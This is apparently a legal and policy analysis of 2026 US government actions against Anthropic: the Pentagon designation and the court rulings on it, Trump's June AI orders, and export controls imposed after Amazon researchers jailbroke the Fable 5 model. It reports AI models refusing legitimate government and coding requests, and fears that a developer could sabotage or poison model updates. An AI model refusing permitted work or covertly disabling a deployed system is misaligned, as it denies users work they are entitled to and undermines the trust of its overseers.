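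Her first ground was retaliation. A company claiming retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

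The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been publicly discussing how far the government should go in using powerful AI. The government didn't dispute that its measures would deter people from speaking. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures remained in force.

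Officials had left unusually plain written evidence of their motives. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael faulted the company for behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public, although the military had accepted the same two restrictions for two years.

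The government replied that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused in private. But its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model no matter what contract it signed. Lin took this as an admission that the company couldn't have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this leeway didn't apply, because customers don't normally order other companies to boycott a supplier, and that the government would have lost even if it had applied. At oral argument on July 30, a government lawyer wouldn't say whether officials could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. Parloff's live blog, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), covers the hearing.

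Lin also found a violation of due process. The government must normally hear from a company before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right, in this case the right to be considered for federal contracts. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. The appeals court left the listing in place, as a lower court had in 2025, but found that the Pentagon should have let Hesai respond first. Lin saw no reason to apply a different rule to Anthropic's designation.

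A hearing could well have made a difference. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it couldn't do either. A model installed on military systems doesn't change, the company has no access to it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. In court the government dropped Michael's argument, which had been the main reason for the designation, and warned instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

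The APA claims went mostly the same way. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's boycott. Lin found four further problems with the designation itself:

1. The 2010 law is about the risk that an adversary will covertly sabotage a system, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.
2. Hegseth declared that nothing milder would work, but no document discussed any alternative. His letters to six congressional committees left out the discussion that the law requires.
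3. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.
4. The stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael wrote them one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and officials kept seeking Anthropic's help afterwards.

Lin noted that in April the White House had discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to news reports at the time, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos.

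Anthropic lost on a few points. It didn't show that Trump had exceeded the President's constitutional powers, and Lin ruled for several agencies on one of the APA claims because they had taken only provisional steps. Her reasoning against the government-wide ban and the boycott is very strong. The Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic is a closer question, since a buyer can honestly lose confidence in a supplier during a bitter negotiation. Even so, Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

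### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend it on March 11, and on April 8 three judges refused but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes their reasoning. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

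This comparison understated the harm to Anthropic. The company had also alleged that officials were punishing it for its speech, and courts usually treat the loss of a constitutional right as serious harm even when it costs little money. But the judges had good reason to be cautious, because they had to decide within weeks and a mistake could have disrupted operations already under way.

The hearing on May 19 left the likely outcome unclear. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the Pentagon would lose, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was scathing about Hegseth's decision. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* focused more on the other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and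 Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and such restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

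Lin had looked at similar incidents and considered them minor. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. After an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

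The different wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement. The 2018 law doesn't require an adversary, and it covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a much narrower measure, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain but didn't affect other agencies or private business.

The courts disagreed more directly on the constitutional questions. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He also thought it was enough that the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then let the company contest it. Lin had found that Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

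The D.C. Circuit's interpretation of the 2018 law could apply to many other AI developers. Developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and all large models are unpredictable. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If a built-in refusal and a contract dispute are enough to blacklist a company, the main limit on the power may be a secretary's choice of target.

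CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, warned of growing uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objected that the majority had used a dictionary to settle key questions when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would rehear the case. He cited three major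 cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### Must the military control its tools?

The Pentagon's best argument, which has little to do with sabotage, is that officers who plan an operation around software need to know that it will work and that nobody outside the chain of command can withhold it. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If he remembered the meeting correctly, an urgent operation might have had to wait for a company executive to respond.

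Anthropic's critics also object on democratic grounds that voters elect the President, who commands the armed forces, but have no say over Amodei. They question why a company should be able to forbid a use of force that Congress has left lawful.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the April decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

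All this gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, and neither Anthropic nor Lin denied that it could. It is less clear why the Pentagon also needed to designate the company a security risk. Government lawyers answered that cancelling contracts wouldn't remove Claude from products that other contractors supplied. That is a real problem, because the military got Claude largely through other firms. But Michael hadn't mentioned it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontracting to excluded companies.

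Anthropic had far more outside support. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists another from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; and the libertarian Cato Institute. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google also supported the company. These groups disagree on many issues, including how much the government should regulate AI, so their support is hard to dismiss as partisan.

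Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, and feared similar treatment "without any prior findings or process". A group of 38 AI professionals warned that the measures would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong. The government depends on developers for candid information when it vets their models, and a company that could lose its federal business over a public disagreement has a reason to say less about what its models can't do safely.

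### What the courts could see, and how long they took

Lin could test the government's reasons because the APA required the Pentagon to produce its file, and the file contained no secrets the Pentagon wanted to withhold. As with Xiaomi in 2021, the Pentagon set out its reasoning in a short memo, and the reasoning proved unsound when read carefully. Anthropic couldn't have used the APA in this way against BIS.

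Anthropic also benefited from the officials' carelessness. They announced their decision on social media, insulted the company and wrote the justification afterwards. If a more careful secretary had prepared a longer memo in advance, perhaps with a classified annex, and kept his opinion of the company to himself, the same motive would have been much harder to prove in court.

Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. That was quick for a court and probably prevented much of the damage. The government later cited Anthropic's revenue growth that spring as evidence that the company hadn't suffered, but by then the injunction had suspended most of the measures. A smaller developer might have struggled to pay for two urgent lawsuits, or to keep its customers for those 27 days.

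The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer had given staff 180 days to remove the company's products. That deadline would have passed at the start of September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Because the Pentagon used two statutes that have to be challenged in different courts, it could lose badly in one court and still keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

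## The two presidential orders of June 2026

While both of Anthropic's lawsuits were pending, President Trump signed two directives on AI within four days. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, he ordered the classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on June 5, covers the security agencies' own use of AI and the companies that supply it.

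### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic's Mythos model called the administration's hands-off policy into question that spring because it could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software on its own. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other White House officials resisted, and the draft order that emerged in May was voluntary.

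Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text and several explanations for the cancellation. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, who advised him on AI, had reportedly argued the night before that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. Politico also reported that some leading chief executives couldn't attend. Lawfare quotes a source who thought that Trump "just hates regulation", and complained that the White House had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI.

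Twelve days later Trump signed nearly the same text in private. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions and finds only two notable differences. The government would get access to a model for up to 30 days instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and officials now had to consult the Commerce Secretary as well as the director of NIST. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter period "the AI industry's latest victory". BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the victory was minor and that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war".

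The leaked draft supports Cooksey, because it already contained the order's disclaimer of licensing word for word. The industry gained 60 days, but the scheme's legal character did not change.

The shorter period makes the testers' job harder. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) collected ten reactions from experts at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. One of them, Raul Brens, pointed out that the government had needed about two months to coordinate a response to Mythos, and doubted that 30 days would be enough. Staffing is another constraint. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* put CISA's remaining staff at 2,200 and CAISI's at 20 to 30 full-time employees. On the other hand, a developer that waited 90 days could lose customers to a rival that hadn't volunteered.

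### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly in charge of the scheme and gave them until August 1 to set it up. The text doesn't mention CAISI, which had been testing models for such dangers, although it lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the bodies to consult. Tess deBlanc-Knowles worried that developers wouldn't know which agency to work with on what.

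Clause 3(a) creates the classified benchmark, a set of tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". The scheme covers no other danger, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own result.

The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and Pentagon officials. None of them has a veto. The Commerce and Treasury departments help to design the test but aren't among those consulted on this decision.

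On a strict reading, the order gives nobody the express job of deciding whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. The director makes "such a determination", but the words just before that phrase concern where to set the threshold. Commentators generally assume that the director also decides whether a model exceeds it, which is probably what Trump intended.

Under clause 3(b)(i), developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would count as a covered frontier model. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can plan around a secret threshold, but the developer must disclose the model first.

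Under clause 3(b)(ii), developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public, which many summaries got wrong. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, warned that public release typically comes after the partner stage, so the delay before public release can be longer than 30 days. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last.

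The same clause makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, "use" and nondisclosure. The requirement on use may be the most important, since a strict limit could stop the NSA from spying with a model it obtained for testing. The order doesn't specify such a limit and leaves the details to the agencies and developers.

Under clause 3(b)(iii), the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Anthropic had already released a dangerous model in stages, giving chosen organisations early access to Mythos under Project Glasswing, but the government's part in choosing the partners was new. In section 2, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Safa Shahwan Edwards of the Atlantic Council welcomed this but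 noted that many such organisations lack the staff to use the tools well.

Trump declared in clause 3(c) that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This doesn't rule out requiring a licence under other powers, because the disclaimer covers only section 3 and clause 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including BIS's power over exports. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Anthropic later that month without contradicting the order.

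Clause 5(c) is the usual provision that the order creates no enforceable rights, so if officials kept a developer's model for 40 days, the developer couldn't sue under the order itself. It would have to base its claim on a separate agreement with the government, a statute or the Constitution.

The order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council called the choice of the Treasury puzzling, because an inspector general had just reported that the existing national database of flaws suffered from overlapping mandates and too little money. The NSA's role raises a conflict of interest familiar from cryptography, and the order does not require the agency to report a flaw for repair before exploiting it. Jen Roberts, also of the Atlantic Council, expects the benchmarking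 to give the United States a significant intelligence advantage, because officials will learn before anyone else what each model can attack.

### What the order leaves out

The order leaves several matters open:

- Criteria for trusted partners. Trump gave a purpose, which was to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but no standard that a company could show it had met.
- An appeal, either for a developer that disputes the NSA director's decision or for a company that officials reject as a partner.
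- What follows the 30 days, both for the government's access and for the public's.
- What officials may do about a bad result. They can presumably ask for changes or a delay, but the order doesn't mention either.
- Reports to Congress, whether public or classified.
- A watchdog. The order gives no role to a privacy office, an inspector general or PCLOB.

An executive order needn't settle every detail, and the officials who wrote the framework that summer could have filled most of these gaps. But Trump didn't require them to, and they never published the framework. Inspectors general can still audit the scheme under their own statute. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council saw a "structural accountability gap", because Congress, the states and companies such as utilities would have to act on assessments they couldn't check.

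### Readings of the order

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach", as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council agreed, arguing that the government has to keep American companies ahead of China while limiting the dangers of their models, and that a voluntary scheme with classified tests does both better than licensing would. Crews and Melugin, writing for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, praised the rejection of licensing but were wary of officials choosing trusted partners. Ferren's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* called the order a good start that needed more robust policy behind it.

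Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, thinks the order has the right design but should bind all developers. In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), she concedes that AI models are harder to test than drugs. A drug has a known formula, but a model's behavior depends on later training, what users type and the other systems it connects to. She argues that hacking is an exception because a model either exploits a real flaw or it doesn't, so officials can build a usable threshold for hacking even if nobody can yet build a good one for other harms. A voluntary scheme applies that threshold only to willing developers, so it misses the reckless ones.

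She is right about the willing developers, which is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to prevent attacks on hospitals and banks. Her argument about testing is less complete. A test can show that a model broke into a system, but someone still has to judge how much hacking ability is too much, and the same ability helps people who repair flaws. Outsiders also can't confirm that a classified test is objective.

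Benton Heath reads the order differently in his Just Security essay. He borrows the idea of a "chokepoint" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who used it to describe a state's power to cut others off from a network they depend on. Heath thinks the Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling this kind of access, rewarding allies and punishing enemies. He compares the order with export controls on chips, and with an offer to give universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted new obligations.

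On this reading, the review matters less than the group of trusted partners, because the government and a few developers can keep a designated model among themselves for as long as they like. Trump told officials to design the framework with AI developers and mentioned no one else. Heath also notes that the law firm A&O Shearman soon began urging companies to approach the agencies "proactively" for trusted-partner status.

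The order's text permits what Heath fears, but developers have a strong reason to resist it because they earn far more by selling a model widely than by lending it to a few partners. They can also leave the scheme, which is voluntary. Heath allows that the order might have no effect. He is more convincing about those without early access, such as a small security firm that has no criteria to cite when a larger competitor gets a powerful model months before it does.

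Heath and Rosenblat disagree most sharply about whether to make the scheme compulsory. She thinks this would fix the scheme, while he thinks it would entrench the insiders' advantage. If Congress made the present scheme compulsory without adding criteria or an appeals process, officials would have more of the power that worries Heath. A compulsory scheme with both would be much closer to ordinary regulation.

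### NSPM-11 and the government's suppliers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the first two, agencies must get the best commercial models to their staff quickly and adjust them where necessary. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) argued that President Biden's 2024 memorandum had slowed adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It also cited the Pentagon's May agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. The dispute with Anthropic had shown that dependence on one supplier was a real problem, and buying from several is a sensible remedy that doesn't require punishing anyone.

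Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

For a model installed on the military's own computers, the rule changes little, since Anthropic already couldn't disable or alter Claude there. The rule is harder to enforce for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since whoever runs the servers can switch them off even if a contract forbids it. The wording might also cover the models' own refusals. If a developer trains a model to decline certain tasks, an agency could say that the developer has prevented its use. The D.C. Circuit reasoned along similar lines in September, under a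 different law, when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including work the companies do as subcontractors. The government has long been able to end a contract "for default" when a supplier fails to perform, or "for convenience" when the supplier has done nothing wrong, but NSPM-11 makes termination mandatory in these cases. An agency head can grant waivers of up to a year, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require a report to Congress or a hearing for the company.

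Trump didn't name Anthropic, but Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon official, both connect these provisions with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. They wrote separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026).

Ending a contract is legally safer for the government than designating the supplier a supply chain risk, because it doesn't require a finding that the supplier threatens security and doesn't affect the supplier's private customers. But the rule against retaliation still applies, and the phrase "pattern of conduct" is vague enough to cover a company's public criticism as well as its contract terms. Horowitz also raised a practical objection, asking how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading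 AI company.

### Accountability and the missing rules

The accountability clause bars the security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on censorship is broader than its 2024 predecessor, which covered only unlawful suppression of speech. The ban on surveillance adds little to existing law, and it does not address Amodei's earlier objection that the law itself allows too much surveillance.

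Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping these promises. Trump also repealed the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which included its framework of banned and high-impact uses. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that NSPM-11 provides nothing comparable and gives agencies little information on how to protect rights in practice. That describes the text accurately, but EPIC was writing four days after the signing, and much still depended on the new policy on AI in national security systems that Trump had ordered within 90 days.

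EPIC also objected to the word "citizens". The clause refers to laws protecting "the privacy of American citizens" and then to their "privacy and civil liberties", although the Constitution and many privacy rules also protect noncitizens. The 1978 surveillance law, for example, covers permanent residents. A presidential memorandum can't take those rights away, and Trump included the usual instruction to follow applicable law. The same clause also requires agencies to respect constitutional protections, and that phrase doesn't mention citizenship. The wording could still cause a practical problem, because officials had to rewrite their internal policies to match the memorandum, and someone who copies its language may leave permanent residents out of a rule that should include them.

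By September 3, the date of the first deadlines, the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget office were to issue the new policy, with reporting requirements. No public version seems to have appeared by early December. Agencies may have received one privately, but in that case outsiders can't tell what replaced the 2024 safeguards. Another Trump directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, set out the committee's structure and the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for the security of these systems.

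A classified annex was due the same day. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the annex might describe particular weapons or intelligence targets. But it could also contain exceptions to the published promises, and the public would have no way of knowing.

Trump also gave Defense Secretary Hegseth until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In late July, Tan (2026) still described the update as a future change in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Hegseth not to rush. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force. Horowitz thought an update made sense given how fast the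 technology was changing, but said everything depended on its content.

Other work was due on October 3, including faster procurement, a joint strategy for AI security and standard methods for testing AI systems. White House officials were to review the strategy and the methods before publication. The memorandum sets no publication date for either, so the agencies may have met the deadline even if neither document is public.

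Horowitz found more continuity than change in NSPM-11. People in both parties had long argued that human commanders should remain responsible for military AI, and Biden's memorandum had rested on the same idea. But accountability inside the chain of command works only if the people at the top accept outside checks, and Horowitz doubted whether this White House would keep its word after eighteen months of acting as though executive power had no limits.

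Nguyen viewed the memorandum more favourably. He described it as a reasonable way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it can't build, but thought it left open whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides which uses are acceptable. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. To meet Amodei's objection, Congress would also have to decide what agencies may do with AI and the data about Americans they already hold lawfully.

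## The export order against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6, June and July 2026

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards to stop people from using it to hack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public.

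### Eighteen days

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the launch several times and they hadn't objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered didn't exist yet, so any approval was informal.

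On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, or found a way to word requests that got past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

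Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the two sides then talked almost every day. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed away to reduce friction.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This is understandable because the listed organisations ran or defended American critical infrastructure, whereas Fable 5 had been available to the general public.

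Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

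The third letter was conditional. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The law firm represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government, but its description of the letter seems accurate. Anthropic separately offered officials computing power for their tests and earlier access to its most capable models.

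### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

An is-informed letter, BIS's private notice to one company, takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. The letter to Anthropic worked as follows:

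1. Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user in a country of concern, such as China or Russia.
2. He also cited a provision of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.
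3. He required a licence before Anthropic sent either model to any country or released it to any "foreign person". That term leaves out American citizens and permanent residents, but it includes people in the United States on student or work visas.
4. The regulations call such a release inside the United States a "deemed export" to the person's home country.
5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

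The first provision is a poor match for the order because it deals with military intelligence services in a few named countries, while the order also covered a British hospital and a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

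The second provision is broader but may require more procedure. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice steps that they believe must come before it treats a technology as emerging. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order hadn't gone through interagency review because is-informed letters don't need it. If the lawmakers read the law correctly, Commerce seems to have used the second provision to apply the order worldwide while following the faster procedure of the first.

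Users' nationality probably wasn't officials' main concern. According to Anthropic, officials first demanded that it take the models down altogether. David Sacks also said the government had asked Amodei to fix Fable or withdraw it. Export law gives Commerce no power over what an American company sells to Americans at home, so a ban on foreign users was the closest legal option to a full withdrawal. In practice, the ban had the same effect.

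The nationality rule still affected Anthropic's foreign employees, who couldn't lawfully use Mythos 5 from June 12 to June 26. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed controls based on the nationality of staff who use AI. If a developer could sort its customers by nationality, the next order of this kind might cut off only foreign users, and fewer people would have a reason to object.

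### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Officials designed the export rules around goods, files and blueprints that pass from one party to another. The user of a hosted model sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but the model stays on its developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the developer has exported anything. That depends on what Commerce thinks the developer has released: the model's weights, access to the running model, or the individual answers.

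The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. Anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But Fable's users never received the weights, so a control on them would cover foreign employees who work with them directly, but no ordinary customers.

Access is much harder to fit into the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology, and that even "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily one. A Fable user sees no weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud isn't an export, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website in June. In January the House passed a bill to give BIS power over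 remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code.

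The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because Commerce could argue that distillation has become a practical way to copy on a large scale, whereas the object code rule is based on the assumption that reverse engineering is difficult. Even then, concern about distillation would better justify limits on mass querying, or on users in particular countries, than a ban on all foreigners using the model.

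Rozenshtein suggests a third approach, which treats the models' answers as exports. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable wrote instructions for building one, sending them abroad could well be an export. But Lutnick's letter was about the models, not particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

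Commerce's theory that giving someone access to a model releases it could also weaken its case. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. Under Commerce's theory, Anthropic had released Fable to anyone who signed up, so the exemption might apply. It would not cover Mythos 5, which only a few partners had.

Other legal routes had problems too. The emergency sanctions law doesn't cover "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers, and Trump's 2019 order on communications technology deals with what comes into the country. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead put models with certain abilities into a temporary category on its public control list. This wouldn't by itself make a prompt count as an export, but every developer would know the threshold.

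Rozenshtein called the government's authority "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Based on the published text, the order looks defensible as applied to foreign staff with access to the weights, but weak as applied to almost everyone else it affected.

### Why no court ruled

Anthropic could have applied for a licence. It could also have sued, but the APA exemption for export controls left it only constitutional claims or a claim that Lutnick had plainly exceeded the statute. The last claim would have been stronger than most of its kind because of BIS's own advice on cloud software, but a judge might have found the word "release" too unclear to establish a plain violation.

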